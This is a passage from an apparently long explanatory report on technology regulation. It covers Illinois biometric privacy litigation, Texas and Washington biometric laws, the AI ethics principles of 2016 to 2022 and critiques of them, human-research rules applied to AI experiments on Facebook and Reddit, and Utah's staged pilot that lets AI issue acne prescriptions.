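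A retired judge who mediated the talks said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. Lawyers for the people suing for money therefore negotiated a claim worth 23 per cent of the company, to be paid if it sold shares to the public, merged or found a buyer. At a January 2024 valuation, the claim was worth about $51.75 million. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Each class member from Illinois would receive ten shares of the fund, those from California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else one.

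None of the group's eight original representatives accepted these terms, so the lead lawyers found four others who did. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected on behalf of two members. It argued that the deal made victims endorse the activity they had sued over and might pay them nothing. Twenty-three attorneys general took a broadly similar position, according to Biometric Update's *Objectors appeal Clearview's biometric data privacy settlement approval*.

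A trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on 13 July 2026. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, faulted how the group divided the money. Everyone who had approved the deal came from one of the four favoured states, and nobody had bargained solely for the people who would receive one share. This reason was narrower than the critics' main complaint. The court found nothing inherently unfair in a stake in the company or in the absence of a new injunction, given Clearview's finances and the earlier ACLU order. The case went back to the trial court, where the parties could negotiate again.

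BIPA was the strongest of the claims against Clearview, and Illinois residents would have received the largest shares. But the Act's fixed damages were of limited use because Clearview had little money and a vast number of potential claimants. The order to stop selling to private customers probably protected people more, although it provided no compensation.

### Data the Act does not reach

BIPA also excludes some kinds of scanning, and it exempts government bodies, their contractors when working for them, and financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Union Pacific argued that having government contracts protected it from suits by lorry drivers, but on 30 September 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that the contractor exemption applied only to scans made in the course of the government work. Bilyk (2026), in *Truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific proceeds*,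 estimated that the case could involve thousands of drivers.

A company must also possess or obtain the data. An Illinois court rejected a claim against Apple because face and fingerprint data stayed on customers' devices, outside the company's control, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Case Report* (2023). The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against Samsung because users had not plausibly alleged that it had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. These decisions give companies a reason to design products that keep sensitive data outside their control.

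Software that lets shoppers see a product on their own face has been harder to classify. The Seventh Circuit allowed a class action against Amazon over such a tool to proceed, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025). When an eyewear company invoked the health care exemption, the same court decided that it needed more evidence to judge whether the exemption covered trying on glasses virtually, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

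### Texas and Washington leave it to the attorney general

Texas's present statute dates from 2009. A company that captures a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan for a commercial purpose must first tell the person and obtain consent, though not necessarily in writing. It must restrict disclosure, take reasonable care of the data and destroy it within a reasonable time, generally within a year after the purpose ends. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, and the money goes to the state.

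Washington's statute, which took effect in July 2017, is weaker. A company that adds biometric data to a database for a commercial purpose must give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use. The law excludes data generated from photographs and video, so a case like the one over Facebook's photo tags would have been hard to bring under it. It also exempts many security uses. Hartzog observed in the 2020 chapter *BIPA* that Illinois was then the only state whose biometric law let individuals sue.

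| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2008 | 2009, in its present form | 2017 |
| Before collection | Written notice and a written release | Notice and consent | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Public retention policy | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Who can sue | Anyone aggrieved | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Sum for each violation | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual losses if greater | Up to $25,000 | Up to $7,500 under the state's consumer protection law |
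| Who receives it | The people who sue | The state | The state |

For almost 13 years no Texas attorney general brought a case under the statute. The first came in February 2022, against Facebook's owner, Meta, over the same photo-tagging feature that had led to the Illinois settlement. Texas sued Google that October over face and voice data collected by its photo service, its voice assistant and a home camera. No case under Washington's 2017 statute became publicly known in its first eight years. In 2023 the state passed a separate health data law that also covers biometric data. Consumers can sue under that law, but only if they can prove an injury to their business or property.

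In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years to settle claims about biometric data. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion, but that sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing, so the share for biometric data is unclear.

The Meta cases allow the closest comparison between Illinois and Texas. The Illinois case yielded $650 million, or about $51 for each resident counted in the 2020 census, and the Texas case yielded about $48 per resident. An attorney general with a strong statute can therefore recover about as much per resident as a class action, though Texas residents received no direct payment. The cases differ more in timing. Illinois users sued in 2015, while Facebook was still making templates. Texas sued three months after the company announced it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion people's templates.

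Facebook attributed that shutdown to public concern and uncertainty about regulation, and it was under pressure in many places at once, so it is unclear how much the private suits contributed. Ferrero does find, however, that some businesses changed their practices solely to avoid liability under BIPA. Sony sold its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Texas but not in Illinois. Google, by contrast, withheld a feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings from both states when it released the feature in January 2018. Texas had never enforced its law at that point, which suggests that even an unenforced statute can deter a cautious company.

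Comparing the three states also cannot isolate the effect of private suits, because their laws differ in scope and penalties as well as in who may sue. The states' histories are not independent either. Texas officials could see the Illinois suits succeed before filing their own, and companies often use one design nationwide, so Texans may have benefited from suits brought in Illinois. The number of cases is a poor measure of protection, because a state with few suits might have companies that comply, an inactive attorney general or a law that covers very little. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many employers and shops in each state actually obtain consent and delete data on time, and court records do not contain that information.

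Private suits made enforcement less dependent on one official's priorities. In Illinois, thousands of people could bring cases against restaurants, warehouses and railways that an attorney general might never have noticed. The Texas and Washington statutes have produced nothing comparable. Like those statutes, several recent AI laws leave enforcement to attorneys general alone.

### Lawyers' fees and harmless breaches

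Critics of BIPA say it enriches lawyers and punishes employers for missing paperwork. An editorial in the Champaign News-Gazette, *White Castle ruling leaves bad taste in business community's mouth*, accused trial lawyers of wanting companies just healthy enough to keep paying them. In a typical time-clock case, the workers knew they were scanning their fingers, the employer used the prints only to record hours, and nobody stole the prints. A small company that had never heard of the Act could face a claim large enough to force a settlement, whatever the merits. In the Facebook case, users received a few hundred dollars each, while their lawyers shared $97.5 million.

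In *Rosenbach*, the Illinois Supreme Court reasoned that complying with the state's biometric privacy statute should be easy, and that any expense was likely to be insignificant compared with the harm from a leaked fingerprint, which its owner can never replace. For a warehouse in Joliet, compliance means publishing a policy, handing out a notice and collecting a signature. *Untag Me*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, similarly argues that companies should bear more of the burden because they can prevent the harm most cheaply. Customers have no practical way to inspect a database or choose its security.

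Legal fees are harder to judge from their size alone. Few workers would hire a lawyer by the hour to recover $1,000, which is why the 1973 committee on personal records wanted fixed damages and legal costs. Public enforcement can also involve private lawyers. Texas hired outside firms for its case against Meta and tied their fees to the result. Facebook's users kept most of their settlement, as their lawyers received 15 per cent, a fairly low share for a class action.

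The complaint about disproportion was much stronger before August 2024. A $5 million penalty for one worker's time-clock scans bore no sensible relation to anything the worker had lost, and the threat of it could push an employer to settle a weak case. Now that each worker is limited to one recovery, Marcus's employer faces a claim of $1,000 or $5,000 for the same scans. Marcus can still sue even though his print never left the building, and critics will continue to call that a harmless breach. But if he could sue only after a theft, the money would not make his fingerprint secret again, and his employer would have had little reason to ask him before collecting the print.

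## The AI ethics principles of 2016 to 2022 and the arguments over them

While Illinois courts were deciding what companies owed for scanning people's fingerprints, organisations in many countries were publishing principles for AI as a whole. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents and found that 88 per cent were published after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Others came from universities, international bodies, charities, professional societies and a political party. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

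Four sets of principles became especially well known. Google published the first in June 2018. The OECD followed in May 2019 with a recommendation that 42 countries adopted, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted another in November 2021. In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) summarises its five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a person.

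| Document | Contents | Provision for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Seven objectives and four kinds of AI it would not pursue | Google's own internal review |
| OECD, 2019 | Five principles, and five recommendations to governments | Not binding; the OECD follows governments' progress |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Four values, ten principles and advice on eleven areas of policy | Not binding; governments report to UNESCO on what they have done |
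| White House Blueprint, 2022 | Five principles, with examples and technical advice | None; a notice at the front says that it is not binding |

None of the four lets a person harmed by an AI system bring a claim, though some of the wording is fairly exact. UNESCO's recommendation, for example, opposes any use of AI for mass surveillance or for "social scoring", which means rating citizens on their general behaviour. But UNESCO cannot punish a government that does either.

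### What the documents agreed on

Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of the 84 documents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | How the documents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, limitations, even investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether it means avoiding bias, respecting diversity, sharing benefits or letting people appeal |
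| Avoiding harm | 60 | Which harms count: discrimination, loss of privacy, bodily injury, loss of skills |
| Responsibility | 60 | Who is responsible: developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical protection, more research or law |

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020 by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, compared a smaller set of 36 prominent documents and found eight common themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and promotion of human values. All 36 documents mentioned fairness, while about four-fifths of the larger collection did, perhaps because Fjeld and colleagues chose well-known documents whose writers had read one another's work.

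The counts show that the documents converged in vocabulary, but they are weak evidence about conduct. The row on responsibility is the most discouraging for anyone hoping to enforce the principles. Sixty documents called for responsibility or accountability, but they rarely defined either and named different parties as responsible. Thirteen of the 84 did not specify their audience. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear who should oversee AI ethics, which principle should prevail in a conflict, and how an organisation could comply.

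### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's principles have the best-documented later history. In 2018 the company was helping the US military use AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April and dozens resigned the next month. Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and published its principles a few days later, on 7 June. Coldewey reported in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018) that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "concrete standards".

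The seven objectives were general, such as being "socially beneficial". Google also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

1. technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
2. weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people;
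3. surveillance technologies that breach international norms;
4. technologies meant for a purpose that conflicts with generally agreed principles of human rights or international law.

Google's pledge on weapons came closest to an operational rule. It made Google responsible for complying, and an outsider could have recognised a clear breach, such as building a missile guidance system. But Google appointed no outsider to look for breaches. In March 2019 it announced an external advisory council, then dissolved it nine days later after employees objected to one of the members. Google also warned that its list of excluded technologies "may evolve".

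On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. It replaced the old principles with three broad headings, "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that billions of people now used AI, that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in the global competition over the technology.

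In that announcement, Google kept its 2018 commitments to weigh benefits against risks and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The wording of both depends on Google's own judgement. Google dropped the pledge that outsiders had the best chance of checking. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC accused the company of breaking a promise. The law against deception probably offered no remedy, because Google had changed its promise openly and that law had mainly protected people who handed over data under an earlier promise.

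On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had tried to stop the deal from inside and later left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned over military contracts, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Google (2026) still says its AI Principles, in their 2025 version, guide its work.

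The agreement might not have broken even the 2018 pledge, since a general-purpose model's principal purpose is not to injure people, whoever uses it. Outsiders have few ways to find out how the military uses these models. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with Google and three other AI companies, as Biddle described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

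### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The protests at Google in 2018 gave some people hope that developers' consciences would keep companies honest. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, also found the protests somewhat encouraging, but thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on private conviction or a company's fear of bad publicity. Employees who speak up often suffer for it, and bad publicity influences companies only while the public is paying attention.

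The AI documents had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Others had found this resemblance reassuring. The main argument of Mittelstadt, a researcher at Oxford, was that AI development lacks four supports that medicine has for its principles: common aims and fiduciary duties, professional history and norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

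Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The developer of a lending model, the bank that buys it and the applicant whose loan depends on it want different things, and the developer's managers answer to shareholders. Ethical decisions therefore become a contest between interests. Hospitals and drug companies need money too, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to get it.

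OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But under the Delaware law that governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors fail to do so. Users and rejected loan applicants still have no claim on these companies comparable to a patient's claim on a doctor.

**Professional history and norms.** The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847. After many revisions, the code now covers a wide range of particular practices and gives much more weight to patients' own choices. Scandals prompted some of the biggest changes in medical ethics. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits. They often work in large teams where no one understands the whole system, and may never meet the people it affects.

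Medicine's history is the least convincing of the four supports, though its defenders see it as a strength. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to a profession with centuries of ethical writing behind it. Mittelstadt accepts that medical standards have not prevented all abuse, but argues that they at least provide a measure for identifying it. AI development has begun to acquire such measures. Oesterling and colleagues, for example, recommend "datasheets" that record where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, but no professional rule requires developers to use them.

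**Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and an injured patient can sue. In most countries, anyone may write software without a licence. The two large professional bodies in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, can expel members, but expelled members can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a review of research on workplace ethics which found that merely having a code has no detectable effect, but that a code does have an effect when an organisation enforces it and builds it into its culture. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, add that without a regulated profession, it is unclear on whom anyone could impose ethical standards.

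The law has changed more on this point than on the others, because several governments have placed binding duties on AI companies since 2019, but the position of individual developers has hardly changed. Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. He thought it odd to license doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a doctor's judgement. Similar proposals for software engineers go back to the 1970s and have had little success.

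**Methods for putting principles into practice.** Hospitals can draw on ethics committees, accreditation and earlier cases. In AI, somebody has to turn a principle into a norm for a type of product, and then turn that norm into a requirement for one system. Each step involves a new moral choice, so wide agreement on the principle does not justify the final requirement. By 2019, researchers had tried methods for building values into design mostly in universities, and companies under time pressure had reason to avoid the extra cost.

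The shortage of methods has eased. In 2024 Oesterling and colleagues described dozens of techniques for testing systems, protecting data, explaining decisions and measuring bias. Google now bases its annual report on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. These techniques can measure how well a system meets a definition, but somebody must choose the definition first.

Mittelstadt claims only that principles are not enough on their own, and Google's pledge on weapons, which had no outside reviewer and no penalty for breaking it, is a good example. The comparison is somewhat generous to medicine, since US regulators have never established whether review boards make research safer, but the claim doesn't depend on medicine having succeeded.

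### Choosing a meaning for "fairness"

In its 2018 principles, Google promised to avoid creating or reinforcing "unfair bias", but conceded that distinguishing fair from unfair bias "is not always simple". An employer who tries to keep such a promise soon faces the same difficulty.

Suppose a company has 12 management jobs and uses software to choose among 100 applicants, 25 from each of four age groups. Of the 24 who are qualified, 12 are in their forties and each of the other groups has four. The company will hire only qualified people. Oesterling and colleagues use a similar example to compare definitions of fairness, two of which lead to different results here:

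| Age group | Applicants | Qualified | Jobs under demographic parity | Jobs under equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties | 25 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Thirties | 25 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Forties | 25 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Fifties | 25 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Demographic parity requires the software to select the same share of applicants from every group. Each group then gets three jobs, but a qualified person in their forties has a one in four chance of being hired, compared with three in four for one in their thirties. Equality of opportunity requires the software to select the same share of *qualified* applicants from every group. Every qualified person then has a one in two chance, but 24 per cent of all applicants in their forties are hired, compared with 8 per cent in each other group. The company cannot satisfy both definitions unless every group has the same number of qualified people.

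A third definition, counterfactual fairness, requires the recommendation to stay the same if an applicant's age is changed. Software that reserved three jobs for each group would usually fail this test, because it would have to take age into account. The company must also decide who counts as "qualified". If it requires ten years' experience, hardly anyone in their twenties will qualify, and their exclusion will not be measured by equality of opportunity.

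To turn the principle of fairness into a rule that an auditor could check, someone would have to write a sentence such as "Every year, an employer that uses hiring software must show an independent auditor that it selects qualified applicants from each age group at rates within five percentage points of one another." Writing that sentence requires choosing one definition of fairness over others, deciding how much inequality to tolerate, and putting the duty on the employer instead of the software's developer. People who all support fairness could object to each of those decisions.

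Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that its interpretation depends on political and philosophical beliefs over which reasonable people disagree. A general promise of fairness usually leaves a developer to settle that disagreement, and the developer may pick whichever measure is easiest to compute. Even by a good measure, two models can be equally accurate and equally fair to every group, yet one would approve a particular applicant for a loan and the other would reject the same person. Researchers have no agreed way to decide which model is fairer.

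### Does a code of ethics change what developers do?

The ACM says its code of ethics is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer. Most of the dilemmas were based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, participants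 chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Among both students and professionals, those who had seen the code of ethics did not differ significantly from those who had not on any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

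The experiment supports only limited conclusions. It measured what people said they would do, and offered only two courses of action. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a vaguer appeal to ethics. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. On the dilemma about users' data, 56 per cent of participants who had seen the code chose the second option, compared with 42 per cent of the rest. That gap may well be due to chance, since a similar gap is likely to appear in one of 11 dilemmas, but a larger study could have shown whether it was. Studies of codes in other fields have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices.

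The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code once does very little. It does not test codes that employers enforce, which did have an effect in the research Mittelstadt cites. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known disasters than from codes, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

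Interviews help explain why principles have so little influence at work. In a Finnish study described by Corrêa and colleagues, researchers interviewed staff at three health care software start-ups. Developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it, and one participant said, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule." David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). These engineers typically built products from other people's components. Many thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, and assumed someone earlier or later in the supply chain would deal with them. Neither study can show how common such attitudes are, but both describe what happens when nobody is named as responsible for carrying out a principle.

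### Do statements of principle delay law or prepare for it?

Critics have also accused companies of publishing principles to avoid regulation. Mittelstadt finds the charge "difficult to dismiss", because a company that adopts a vague code gives up nothing, gains a reputation for responsibility, and gives politicians a reason not to legislate. The history of web privacy makes this plausible, since the FTC at first advised against a general law while companies were promising to regulate themselves.

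The evidence on whether ethics principles delayed AI legislation is mixed. In Europe, an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the Commission proposed binding legislation two years later, so any delay the guidelines caused was short. The resulting AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines in its preamble. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but it has not passed a comprehensive privacy law either, so ethics statements are unlikely to be the main reason.

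In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed the course that Europe later took. Their *AI4People* framework added a fifth principle, explicability, to the four from medical ethics, and made 20 recommendations to governments and companies. Floridi then served on the European Commission's expert group, whose guidelines adopted a similar list. On this view, principles let people with different interests agree on a direction before they negotiate over details. The AI Act is fair evidence that this can happen. However, its inspections, conformity checks and fines came largely from European product safety law, which is much older than AI ethics.

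Elizabeth Seger defends principles on different grounds in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). Seger largely concedes that they are a poor starting point for writing design rules, but argues that they are valuable because they influence culture. Developers who keep hearing that fairness and safety are part of the job may come to expect this of themselves and their employers. McNamara's experiment does not refute the idea, because culture changes over years and the participants read the code in minutes. Turner's dispute with Google slightly supports it, because the company had published principles that an employee could hold its leaders to, though those leaders could also decide what the principles meant.

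Law did not consistently follow principles in the older regimes, so they do not support some defenders' further claim that principles are the natural first stage. The US rules on federally funded medical research came into force in 1974, more than four years before the Belmont Report, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 came before the fair information practices of 1973. The Privacy Act of 1974 did follow those practices, but the committee that wrote them had asked for penalties and a right to sue in the same report. The Nuremberg Code also preceded the 1974 research rules, but by 27 years.

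## Older rules and new sector rules applied to AI, 2014 to 2026

Most of the older rules never mention AI, but they can still cover it. The Common Rule applies to a study because of who funds it and how the researchers get their data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to a report because of who compiled it and what a business uses it for. Whether either law covers an AI system depends on those tests, not on the technology or how much harm it could do.

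### Experiments on Facebook and Reddit users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw. Its software hid some of their friends' posts, leaving out posts with positive words for one group and posts with negative words for another. Facebook then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The difference was at most about one word in a thousand. Nobody had asked the users, and the three researchers treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy on joining as informed consent.

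Facebook had paid for the work itself, so the Common Rule did not bind it. Guillory and Hancock had helped to design the experiment while at Cornell University. Cornell decided that its review board did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only results, not identifiable data. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but accepted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule. A Maryland law extends the rule to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. Two law professors argued that Facebook had broken this law, but the state brought no case.

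The second experiment used AI to change people's opinions. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, members post a view and invite strangers to change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary members. The invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the target's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from that person's earlier posts. The forum's rules required members to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not disclose theirs.

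A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. Swiss law requires an ethics committee's approval for research on disease and on the workings of the human body, which leaves out most studies of persuasion. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

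| | Facebook, 2012 (published 2014) | University of Zurich on Reddit, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 689,003 users | Members who received or read more than 1,700 comments |
| Consent | A general data policy | None |
| Outside review beforehand | None | A university committee with power only to advise |
| Consequence | An expression of concern from the journal | A formal warning to the lead researcher, banned accounts and no publication |

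The Zurich committee had spotted the two faults that later caused the outcry, so the members needed a reviewer with the power to refuse the study more than they needed a more perceptive one. In the United States, a federally funded version of the study would have required an institutional review board's approval, because the researchers interacted with living people to obtain data. If the money had been private, whether the study needed approval would have depended on state law and the university's own policy. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot on its customers to see which keeps them talking longer is still in much the same position as Facebook was in 2012.

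### Posts and records that already exist

If the Zurich researchers had posted nothing on the forum and had only copied its members' posts to train a model to predict people's politics, they would probably have needed no review under the Common Rule. The rule exempts research on existing information that is publicly available. It also exempts research on existing records if the researcher records the information in a way that does not readily reveal whose it is.

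In *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (July 2022), the US health department's advisory committee on research ethics explained that regulators had developed these exemptions before large-scale data analysis was common. It concluded that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data. A study of existing data would need a board's review only if the data were not public, the researcher could readily tell whose they were, and no other privacy rules, such as the federal medical privacy law, covered them. Even then, the committee expected most such studies to count as minimal risk and to qualify for fast-track review without individual consent.

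The committee had two deeper objections. First, removing names no longer reliably hides people's identities, because combining datasets can reveal who they are, and a model can infer facts they never disclosed. Second, the rule leaves out some harm to groups, because it bars boards from weighing a study's long-range risks but lets them weigh its long-range benefits. If a model learns to detect signs of depression in people's posts, the board can count earlier treatment as a benefit but can't count the risk that insurers will use the model to refuse people coverage. The committee urged the health secretary to re-examine what makes data identifiable but, like the committee in Zurich, it could only advise.

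The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule, held a workshop on AI two years later. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records how Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech showed that changes to a study can take it outside the rule. Researchers are plainly studying people if they give volunteers one meal in front of a television and another without it to see how much they eat, or if they have a robot teach volunteers about food. But if they train an algorithm on old records without names to predict how much somebody will eat, they can say they are only building a tool and have no human subjects. If they start with named records and remove the names themselves, they may argue that the study is not "about" anyone. Jenkins suspected that review boards decide such cases inconsistently.

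Sending all of this work to the review boards would add to their load. Eric Mah, who helps run clinical research at the University of California, San Diego, warned the workshop that the boards are already overburdened and may not understand the technology. Duke University's medical school instead requires every algorithm that could affect patient care to go through a separate committee, which concentrates on those it considers riskiest. The rule applies whether or not anyone calls the work research. But Duke wrote the rule for itself, so it doesn't bind other hospitals.

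### Why consent may be the wrong rule for medical AI

The advisory committee feared that the rules did too little to protect the people whose data was used. Barbara Evans, a law professor, is more concerned that a popular remedy, asking everyone for permission, would make medical software worse. In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* (2023), she uses this problem to argue against any single list of principles for AI. She mainly criticizes the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which developers should seek people's permission before using their data.

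Evans considers software that suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors by comparing a patient with many earlier ones. Suppose a hospital has records on 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them from a minority group. If the hospital asks permission to use the records, and 90 per cent of the majority but only half of the minority agree, it is left with 8,100 records from the majority and 500 from the minority. The minority's share of the data falls from 10 per cent to below 6 per cent. The software then has half as many examples of how disease appears in minority patients, so a rule requiring permission, though meant to respect them, could lead to worse care for them.

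Refusing may not protect their privacy either. If enough similar people agree, the software can infer much the same facts about those who refused. Evans prefers an older approach from medical privacy law, which gives whoever holds the records strong duties, much like those a doctor has to a patient.

The argument convincingly shows that privacy and fairness, which most lists of AI principles place side by side, can require opposite things. A consent rule may not do as much damage everywhere as in the example, because who refuses varies between hospitals. People who remember Tuskegee may also have good reason to refuse. If the law replaces their choice with duties, somebody has to enforce those duties.

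Evans is also wary of claims that a new technology needs its own rules. In the 1990s scholars wanted separate rules for genetic tests, which later proved much like other medical tests. She therefore suggests basing the rules on what the software is for, regardless of the kind of data it contains. Her article covers only tools that assist health professionals, not software that takes over part of their work, which Utah began allowing in 2026.

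### Utah's staged rule for AI prescriptions

American medicine has relied for more than 100 years on laws that allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. These laws also cover AI and bar it from prescribing, but Utah has lifted its restriction for particular companies, under conditions.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. It needs the agency that regulates the industry to do this, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreements can require compensation for users and provide for civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

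On 5 October 2026 a pilot began under which software from the company Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

| Patients | What the doctor does | If the doctor does nothing |
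|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | The patient gets no prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | The patient already has the prescription |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Most decisions never reach a doctor |

If the software overlooks an allergy and recommends a cream containing the allergen, the doctor can stop the prescription for the 60th patient. For the 300th, the doctor may find the mistake only after the patient has started using the cream, but can still warn the patient. For the 5,000th, a doctor will see the case only if it falls into that week's sample or the patient complains.

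The scheme states exactly who must check what, and an inspector could verify from the records that they did. "Ensure appropriate human oversight", a typical AI principle, would fit any of the three stages. The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare serious mistakes. If the software makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the doctor has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If it makes one with one patient in 1,000, there is about a 39 per cent chance that any will occur among the first 500. Even after 500 patients without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams, which helps to explain why the state began with them.

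Patients can also pass through the stages faster than evidence accumulates. Nolla Health has said it treated more than 50,000 people in Norway in six months. At that pace, it would treat the first 500 patients in about two days, while a bad reaction to a cream may take weeks to appear. Patients with a single condition in a single state will arrive more slowly, but a minimum period for each stage would give such reactions time to appear.

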